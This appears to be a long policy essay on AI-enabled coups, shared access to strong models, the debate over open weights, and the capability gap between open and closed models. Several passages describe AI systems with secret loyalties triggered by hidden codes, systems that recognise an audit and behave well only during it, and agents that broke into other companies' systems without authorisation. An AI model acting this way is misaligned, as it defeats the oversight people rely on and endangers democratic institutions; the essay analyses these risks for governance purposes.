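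The most detailed argument for sharing access this way is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such AI was some way off when they wrote in April 2025. AI's hacking ability is now much closer to that level, as shown by the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without a person directing each step.

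### Why seizing power takes accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs help. A general needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, and a president who wants to rule without a legislature needs officials to carry out unlawful orders. Those soldiers and officials can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

A coup plotter doesn't need most of the army. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest believe everyone else has gone along. In mature democracies, even a tenth is very hard to recruit, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

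If a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, whoever controls the systems' instructions could seize power without recruiting anyone. Forethought calls this the risk of singular loyalty, meaning AI that openly puts one leader's orders first. This could happen without a plot if an army that fears a foreign rival rushes to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. After a takeover, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI too.

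A second risk is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but will act for one person when it matters. Forethought thinks a company executive is most likely to be responsible. An executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could order them to build the hidden behaviour into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and an army could eventually buy one. Researchers have already made simple models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. Auditors might miss a more sophisticated version, especially if their own AI were weaker than the company's.

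The third risk is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, and companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. As AI takes over research, fewer employees will need the best models, while a chief executive or head of state could demand versions without safeguards. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* applies this argument to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warns that someone could use a model with its hacking skills to take over autonomous weapons.

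Exclusive access could also help a leader who never uses force. Davidson told AXRP that heads of state who dismantle democracies, as happened in Venezuela, usually have to outmanoeuvre courts, legislators and rival parties over many years. A leader who had very strong AI and could deny it to those opponents would have a large advantage. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up".

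Sharing access is mainly a response to this third risk, because opponents with equally good AI could see what a leader was planning and respond. It also helps auditors look for secret loyalties. It does much less about robots that openly obey one person, which need rules on who may command them.

### Who would get which capabilities

Forethought would share most capabilities with the public but is more careful with the dangerous ones.

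| Capability | Who would have it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise all political parties, company staff and boards, auditors, journalists and foreign governments | Anticipate and answer a leader's political moves |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, outside auditors and government AI safety institutes | Look for secret loyalties |
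| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, then a wider group | Repair flaws before an attacker finds them |
| Weapons design | A restricted group, with several government bodies watching | Stop anyone from building a private force |

The quality of access matters as much as who has it. For strategy, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to have the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. It also notes that sharing a model achieves little if one side has nearly all the compute. A committee that can run ten copies of a model will struggle to check an agency that runs a million. If a capability is too dangerous to share, outsiders should at least see the records of how others use it.

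Courts would use their access differently from legislators. Forethought suggests that judges might be able to veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, but they would need to assess each order quickly. A more ordinary use would be to check technical claims. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the District Court had to decide whether the company could alter or disable a copy of Claude on the Department of War's systems. In a similar case, a court-appointed expert could test the model directly.

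Forethought prefers to give a dangerous capability to a few holders who watch one another, rather than to nobody. It argues that withholding the capability from everyone works only if nobody can get round the safeguards, because anyone who did would have it alone. Sharing it lowers the risk of a coup, but each additional holder adds a risk of theft or misuse.

### Several suppliers and no single project

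Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several developers, so that no one company could take control of the whole force. Even if weapons come from different manufacturers, an AI model used to design all of them could put the same hidden flaw in each. Davidson described a stricter arrangement on AXRP, in which one laboratory's AI controls a robot and another's can shut it down. The two AIs could also audit each other for secret loyalties.

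The shutdown power is essential. Davidson also said that a plotter might succeed with 10 percent of a force if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Suppose an army buys a quarter of its robots from each of four companies, and one company secretly keeps control of its share. If the other robots are designed to stand by whenever the law is unclear, having four suppliers won't prevent a coup.

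Having several suppliers is also a better defence against a company than against a government. A leader who wanted obedient AI could choose the most accommodating seller, and Hegseth reminded Anthropic in February that he had others to choose from. Legislators could prevent this by setting the same limits for every supplier, so that no company would lose business by insisting on them.

Forethought opposes merging frontier development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to check its models with, and the project would have little commercial reason to share them. A secret loyalty or security flaw could then affect every system the government used. However, a single project might be easier to protect from foreign spies and would reduce the pressure to race. Davidson told AXRP that current checks on companies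 are so weak that a very well-designed central project might be an improvement, though he would prefer several regulated projects. If a government centralised development, Forethought would want courts and legislative committees to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models.

### How a committee might check a government system

The US Congress is far from having equal access. Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools that senators are debating how to regulate, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Congress also lacks the technical staff it once had. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the in-house technology office that Congress closed in 1995. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, the two companies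 knew far more about what had happened than the lawmakers who questioned them. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters asking the companies to explain.

Better access could help legislatures test government AI systems for political bias. Suppose a tax agency uses AI to decide whom to investigate, based on tax returns and other records, and opposition legislators suspect that the system singles out the president's critics. An oversight committee obtains a copy of the system and 20,000 past files with the names removed. The committee's own model writes a second version of each file, identical except that the taxpayer has donated to an opposition party. If the agency's system selects 600 of the original files and 1,200 of the altered ones, the committee has strong evidence that such donations affect the choice,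 because nothing else has changed.

A fairly weak model could run that test, but the committee would need one as good as the executive's if someone had hidden the bias. For example, the system might treat everyone fairly except chosen targets, whose files officials had marked with an unusual code. Ordinary test files wouldn't include the code, so the committee's model would have to search the training data and software for signs of it and try a vast number of odd inputs. If the agency's system were much more capable than the committee's model, it might also recognise the test and behave well until the test ended. An equally capable model wouldn't guarantee that the committee found the code, but it would give them a reasonable chance.

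The same methods would catch honest mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a British welfare system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no useful way to object, because the staff they spoke to relied on the system's unexplained results. If a parliamentary committee had been able to test the system before launch, it might have spared many of them an investigation.

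The committee would lose this check if its supplier withdrew the model. If the committee had been using Fable 5 through Anthropic's service in June, an executive branch order would have interrupted its investigation of that branch for 18 days. ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled* (2026) reports one congressman's criticism of the order, but this would not have restored the committee's access.

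The committee would notice if its supplier withdrew access. It might not notice if the supplier protected the agency by sending the committee's requests to a weaker model, or by training the model to overlook certain flaws. The committee might then find nothing and tell the public that the agency's system was fair. If the supplier had also built that system, a single secret loyalty could compromise both the system and the audit.

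To guard against this, the committee could plant known faults in practice systems and see whether its model finds them, or repeat the audit with a model from another company. It could also insist on its own copy of the model, as the Department of War had with Claude. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and storing it in several places. The committee could check its copy against the fingerprint before each audit.

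A fixed copy of the model would soon be out of date, so the law would have to entitle the committee to each new version when the executive received it. The committee would also need a legal right of access to the agency's system and files, or it would have nothing to examine with its model.

### Independent capability and the power to stop

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would give oversight bodies that legal right through subpoena power, the authority to compel people to hand over evidence. They argue more broadly that some AI systems have become a centre of power alongside the people, the state and private enterprise, because everyone else has to plan around what the systems do. They compare these systems to corporations, which the law treats as actors for practical reasons, and don't claim that the systems are conscious.

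They draw on Madison to propose that each of the four should be able to check the others. Their proposals include public AI infrastructure, so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on companies, and competition among open, public and private developers. This would make the committee less vulnerable to its supplier. But they say little about how good the public models would have to be. Judging by Apertus, the committee would have to choose between a model it controls and one that matches the executive's. It would probably need both, with the public model as a fallback. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

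Even a committee with an excellent model may be unable to act on what it finds. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that at most frontier laboratories an outsider can ask questions, give warnings or publish concerns, but can't stop anything. It defines control as requiring someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt it in time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. An outside reviewer with full access could easily have recognised the problem just as late.

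Some laboratories have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that this arrangement lacks three features of bank supervision: a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, both sides know in advance how a dispute will escalate, and the supervisor can ultimately order the bank to act. They would pay AI supervisors from a fund to which all participating laboratories contribute. They would also let someone independent of the chief executive block a laboratory from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

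Such powers can go unused, as the paper's own example shows. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the kind of record-keeping they recommend.

Legislatures can already stop a government programme by refusing to fund it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that they fund military AI only if they are told who can halt a system and who checks that person's decisions. The details could stay secret, but the existence of each decision record would have to be disclosed. A committee could judge much better whether the answers were true if it had tested the system itself.

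### Whether access would survive a determined leader

Shared access depends on companies and governments continuing to grant it to people who may embarrass them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A government can't rewrite a contract on its own, and cutting off other powerful people would give them a reason to resist. Many would-be plotters are opportunists who might never try without an easy chance. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even today's leaders have reason to agree on limits.

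Events in 2026 only partly support the argument about contracts. The Department of War could not change Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could blacklist the company and turn to other suppliers. The District Court sided with Anthropic only months later. Other institutions can resist, but they may be too slow to keep access open while it is needed.

The argument about opportunists is stronger, because a safeguard can deter them without being impossible to remove. The June directive required no public justification. If a statute had required a judge's approval before anyone could cut off a legislative committee's access, the administration could still have tried to do so, but it would have had to explain itself to the judge first. The hope for an early agreement looks weaker. Leaders will accept limits most readily while they don't know who will benefit, and by late 2026 the leading companies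 and the government with authority over them could make a fair guess.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are also sceptical of contracts, which they say are least binding in the most important cases. A laboratory ordered to stop years of work could withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. They would still start with contracts, because these are quicker, and have insurers and others require laboratories to accept supervision. But they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

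In its follow-up, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought also doubts that companies can police how governments use their models. Government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data, so the company may never learn how officials are using its AI. That leaves more of the oversight to legislatures, which often lack both access and expertise.

A legislature may also lack the motive to investigate the president. If the president's party has a majority, its leaders could decline to use the committee's access or repeal the law that guarantees it. Forethought therefore wants several members of every major party to receive information about frontier systems, and all parties to have access to strategic AI where it isn't public. This would work only if minority members could run their own tests without the committee chair's permission. Otherwise the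 legislators with the most reason to investigate the president couldn't do so.

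## The case against spreading powerful AI

Every plan for countervailing AI gives more people or institutions access to strong models, and some of these new users may be dangerous. Most critics also worry about concentrated power, but they doubt that spreading capability will reduce it, and some expect it to make things worse. Their arguments apply most strongly to publishing model weights, and much less to giving a court or an audit office its own copy of a model.

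### Weights that nobody can recall

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer can block the account, tighten the safeguards or switch off the service. None of this works once the weights are public, as Dario Amodei pointed out in a July 2026 reply to the industry's open letter, published on Anthropic's website.

Amodei's main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with materials that are easy to get. The defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. A defender with the same model would still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate people, so equal access would still leave the defender at a disadvantage. Amodei offers this as a worry rather than a finding. He thinks broad access is "at least as likely" to favour attackers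 as defenders, and he wants tests to settle the question.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw open weights. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. It also would not address his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret and never publish it.

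Anthropic asks for narrower measures. It wants the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling. It also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, it wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to work, and he hopes China would agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

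The effect of mandatory testing on open models depends largely on what happens to those that fail. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. As far as he can tell, Amodei's statement doesn't address that case. A closed developer whose model fails can add a filter and test again, but people who download an open model can remove the filter. If failing a test blocked publication, mandatory testing could end open release near the frontier without a ban. Amodei points, though, to research on new training methods that might make open models safer.

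Supporters of open weights have a good answer about software. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model can't protect billions of devices, whereas cheap local models could check them for phishing and suspicious activity. But this answer doesn't carry over to biology, because nobody can repair the human immune system within days, as defenders can with software. Buterin probably has the better answer there. He argues that air filters and masks work against a virus that nobody has identified yet, so people can use them before there is a vaccine, although most buildings don't have the filters.

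Nathan Lambert responds that the delay between closed and open models gives people time to prepare. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he calls this delay a "natural buffer" and thinks it is important to keep. He judged in July that even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm, but he expects far more dangerous models. He also concedes that a delay of three, six or nine months is very short. That may be enough time to repair important software, but it is far less than the years Amodei expects a biological defence to take.

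### Why compute may keep power where it is

Open weights might also fail to spread much power, even if nobody misused them. In August, Amodei wrote in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker that AI is "structurally" a technology that tends to concentrate power. He attributes this to the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. The organisation with the most chips can train the best model and run the most copies of a model that everyone has. He therefore thinks open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power to whoever owns the most compute, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps their hardware suppliers. He doesn't conclude that only one or a few companies will survive, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

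Bostrom noticed the same shift in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) but was less troubled by it. He reasoned that computing power matters more if everyone has the same algorithms, and that it was fairly widely distributed. A single company seemed more likely to make a secret breakthrough than to control most of the world's chips. That argument was reasonable in 2017, but it is less convincing now, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power.

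Companies that give away their models' weights may also keep power over their users. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares Chinese developers to the telecoms company Huawei and warns that they can make users dependent on them by giving away the model and selling everything around it.

How much this matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose a newspaper and a ministry run the same open model, the newspaper on 100 chips and the ministry on 10,000. If the newspaper needs a week to read all the ministry's published contracts, the ministry's extra chips don't stop it from finishing. But if both are searching the newspaper's network for flaws, the newspaper to fix them and the ministry to break in, the ministry will usually find them first. Amodei's argument is therefore strong when two sides compete directly, but weaker when one side only has to examine the other, which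 is much of what a counterweight does.

Kimi K3 also shows that spending doesn't fully determine how good a lab's models are, since Moonshot came close to OpenAI and Anthropic with far less money. Amodei credits distillation for much of China's progress, while Lambert thinks it played at most a small part in K3. But Lambert accepts that catching up is cheaper than leading, so a follower's low costs don't prove that it could lead.

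Amodei would restrain the companies through institutions instead. He compares them to courts, which can feel "stuffy and elitist" but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice. He supports government testing of models before release, with stricter tests for frontier models. He also favours a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. He thinks the rules should slow the leading companies without restricting their challengers.

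The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that only rich companies could afford the testing and that a ten-person startup could not cope with the paperwork. Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic has backed exempt small companies, citing a $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. That exemption protects the startup but is less help to a larger developer that gives away a near-frontier model and earns little from it.

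The more serious gap is that Amodei's rules would constrain AI companies, whereas it was the government that cut off Fable 5 in June. A supervisory body could give the government another way to do that. Courts can restrain a government, but they were slow to help Anthropic, and a downloaded copy of a model keeps working while the courts decide. Amodei wants rules that leave room for open weights, so he is arguing against relying on open weights alone.

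### Faster races and weaker agreements

Bostrom's larger worry was that openness would make it harder to develop AI safely. By openness he meant publishing code and research as well as finished systems. If every developer can use the same methods, the leader's advantage shrinks. He imagined a team that has nearly finished a superintelligent system but needs six more months to make it safe. A team with a long lead can take the six months, but one with a close rival may be overtaken if it does. The same problem arises if a safe version of the system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

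The danger depends on the number of rivals as well as how close they are. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why Bostrom expects a larger group to include someone reckless. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the incentives. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the model is solved for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

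Bostrom also questions whether many AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AI systems built from the same published code might also share a flaw and fail together. Even if AIs did balance one another, ordinary people could end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek protection from whichever large state looked likely to win.

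Bostrom also counts it in openness's favour that closer competition makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Publishing weights shares less than the openness he analysed. Alexander points out that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could, so release creates many users but far fewer new competitors. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is close to Forethought's proposals for shared access and adds no competitors.

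In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a danger that remains even if nobody races. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal, and someone would eventually bomb a city.

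His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even terrible crimes, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

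If an AI model could supply a black ball, releasing it would be dangerous even if nearly everyone who downloaded it meant well. But Bostrom's general remedy is constant worldwide surveillance of everyone, and a government capable of that would be very hard to check. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA. Howard, who wants open models, also asks for controls on DNA printers. Such measures block a dangerous physical step without restricting general-purpose models.

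*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy of non-proliferation, modelled on controls over nuclear and chemical weapons. States would track where advanced chips are and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small pariah states. Developers would guard the weights of their strongest models against theft and build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests. The paper lists open-weight AI among the factors that increase the risk of terrorism.

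Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, and the comparison is quite good because inspectors can count both. It doesn't extend to published weights, so non-proliferation can only work before release. To restrain the states themselves, they rely on the threat that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance. That threat might restrain Washington or Beijing abroad, but it would not protect a citizen whose own government misused AI.

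### Who pays when models are free

Dean Ball called open weights an "insurance policy" in March 2026. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 he criticised open-weight models in a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that they are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI. If they dominate, he argued, one probable outcome is "full AI communism", a "dystopian hellscape" in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure.

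The argument is roughly that anyone with enough chips can host a free model, so hosts compete until the price barely exceeds the cost of running it. Closed laboratories then have to cut their own prices, which leaves them less to spend on the next model, and investors contribute less because they expect smaller profits. If private money runs out, only governments can pay for the next generation. Ball added that while he worked in government, supposed champions of fast progress had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

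If he is right, open weights could produce the concentration they are meant to prevent. A state that pays for every frontier model decides which ones exist. People could keep using the models already published, but they would depend on the state for anything better.

Ball had defended open AI for years. Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which he wrote the week SB 1047 was introduced in 2024, attacked the bill on the assumption that open-source AI was good for both innovation and safety. The July post isn't a complete reversal. In March he had already told Interconnects that a model built by a global consortium would be "a socialist outcome", and in July he said he might accept the risk of publishing a model like K3. He also dismissed talk of banning open source. But he guessed that a better strategy for the administration would be to issue vague warnings, which "needn't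 be that well justified", about Chinese models until regulated companies stopped using them, which would benefit his new employer.

Stout replies that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies and volunteers supply free software without a state to run it, and Linux became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers value frontier models, they will keep paying for them, and if they don't, then by the market's standard the extra quality isn't worth the price. This overlooks the possibility that customers would value a much better model in five years but won't pay enough today to fund it.

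In *America Should Out-Open China*, the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center responds to Ball's argument that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, needs enormous capital. It says the internet did too, yet its protocols stayed open while companies made fortunes from the cables, data centres and services. This argument has the same weakness as Konwinski's comparison with the internet, because the shared protocols cost little to develop, unlike the weights of a frontier model.

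Companies that sell chips or hosting might still pay for open models. That would avoid the state monopoly Ball describes, but whoever owns or sells compute would choose the models, much as Amodei predicts.

Lambert, in Interconnects, agrees with Ball that open models reduce investment at the frontier, but thinks this is good for society because it leaves more time to solve hard problems and less power in the hands of a few laboratories. Lower investment would also slow the race that Bostrom feared openness would tighten, so these two criticisms of open weights partly conflict. The race could become both slower and closer, but critics can't give both dangers full weight.

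### One project for the allies

Some people who worry about racing want to build the kind of state-led supplier that Ball fears. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets first access. As a pilot, the partners would train a frontier model on a cluster in the United States, protected by American security agencies. If that went well, they could merge the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Chipmakers might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership for a set period.

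An allied project would end the race among its members and give them a long lead over everyone else, so they would have time to stop and test. Belfield compares it with a private project and a national one on seven criteria. It ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate.

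Belfield admits that a national project would be "a significant concentration of power" and that someone could misuse it to undermine democracy. The allied version is supposed to be safer because it includes several decision-makers. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies and companies more likely to have a right to be consulted than a vote. Their main protection is that they could leave, taking their money, chip equipment and researchers with them. That protection would weaken as the project succeeded, because once they had merged their own projects into it and chipmakers sold only to the partnership, they would lose access to frontier AI if they left.

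Belfield also wants strong protection for whistleblowers and robust oversight by Congress and the courts. That oversight would need the kind of access that Forethought recommends. Allies would have to trust the government that cut off their citizens in June.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander takes a position between the two camps. He thinks open weights probably won't last, because someone will eventually use them to do enough damage that governments ban them. But he opposes spending effort on a ban now, and he thinks open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He writes that there are other ways to stay free, but they are fewer and harder.

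He would wait because he thinks people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then overreact once one has begun. Campaigning for early action is thankless and uses up goodwill, so he argues that safety advocates should do it only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, in his view, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it because, although hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, the government would step in long before the internet collapsed.

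Biological attacks are the hard case, but Alexander argues that AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. In his example, a poisoner who would have killed one person with anthrax will kill two. He expects the government to panic and ban open models well before anyone can wipe out a town. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none may happen between the two stages. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people.

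Rough arithmetic suggests the objection is stronger than he allows. Suppose attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and the dangerous interval lasts six months. The chance of no attempt during that interval is about 78 percent. If AI makes attempts four times as frequent, the chance is still about 37 percent. A wave of hacking might alert a government in time, but the government may respond by tightening computer security and doing nothing about biology. Investigators would also have to discover that an attacker had used an open model, and a model running on the attacker's own computer sends no records to its developer.

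Alexander's argument also depends on a ban being effective. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. Waiting is therefore safe only if the strongest model published by then can't do much more harm than the attack that prompted the ban. If open models improved a great deal while investigators were tracing the cause, the ban would come too late.

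A pre-emptive ban would give up the benefits of open weights before anyone knew whether defenders could cope, a drawback Alexander takes seriously. Testing each model before release would be a middle course that kept far more of those benefits, and it could catch a dangerous model while its developer still had the only copy.

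## Whether alternatives can keep up with the frontier

Open models usually match a closed model some months after its release. This delay, called the capability gap, may give people time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who hopes to use an open model to restrain a company or government. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap between three and seven months, and much of the difference between them comes from how analysts measure it.

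### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to measure the gap is to find the day a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the closed record to 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

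Amazon had published Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights two days before. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) reports that Amazon's closed models had made little impression in recent years, and that growing competition among open models pushed it to release Ergo.

The size of the lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over many days. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, to measure how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model. The average for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months.

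"No better" is a generous standard for open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples, so an open model can qualify with a slightly lower score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

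The size of the gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The difference therefore becomes hard to detect after roughly four months, but the open model probably takes six or seven to become as good.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on 1 September, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 60 percent of the price, and by five points on Epoch's index. Three points is a small difference on the first index, where Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software, but its report also lists where open models do badly.

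Such averages hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 came first in a test where developers judge website code without knowing which model wrote it, and it scored within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks. But on professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The widest gap Mozilla reports is in finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

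Governments have studied hacking more closely than any other AI skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on its own private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for hacking and for spatial reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

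| Skill | Open models' lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Attacks on whole simulated networks | Up to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

For the software tasks, Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, that length was about 12 hours. The task length for closed models has doubled every 5.5 months, so it grows by a factor of 1.74 in 4.4 months. An open model 4.4 months behind Opus 4.6 would therefore manage tasks of about seven hours.

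AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might solve to those that need a security expert. It also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2, the best open model when AISI ran the tests, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In the network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall from poor planning as easily as from poor hacking.

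### Whether the gap is closing

In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so open models had narrowed the gap by July 2026. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results how soon open models would match those gains. In October Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, which suggests that open models had not matched them quickly.

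General measures don't show a steady trend either. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap almost closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

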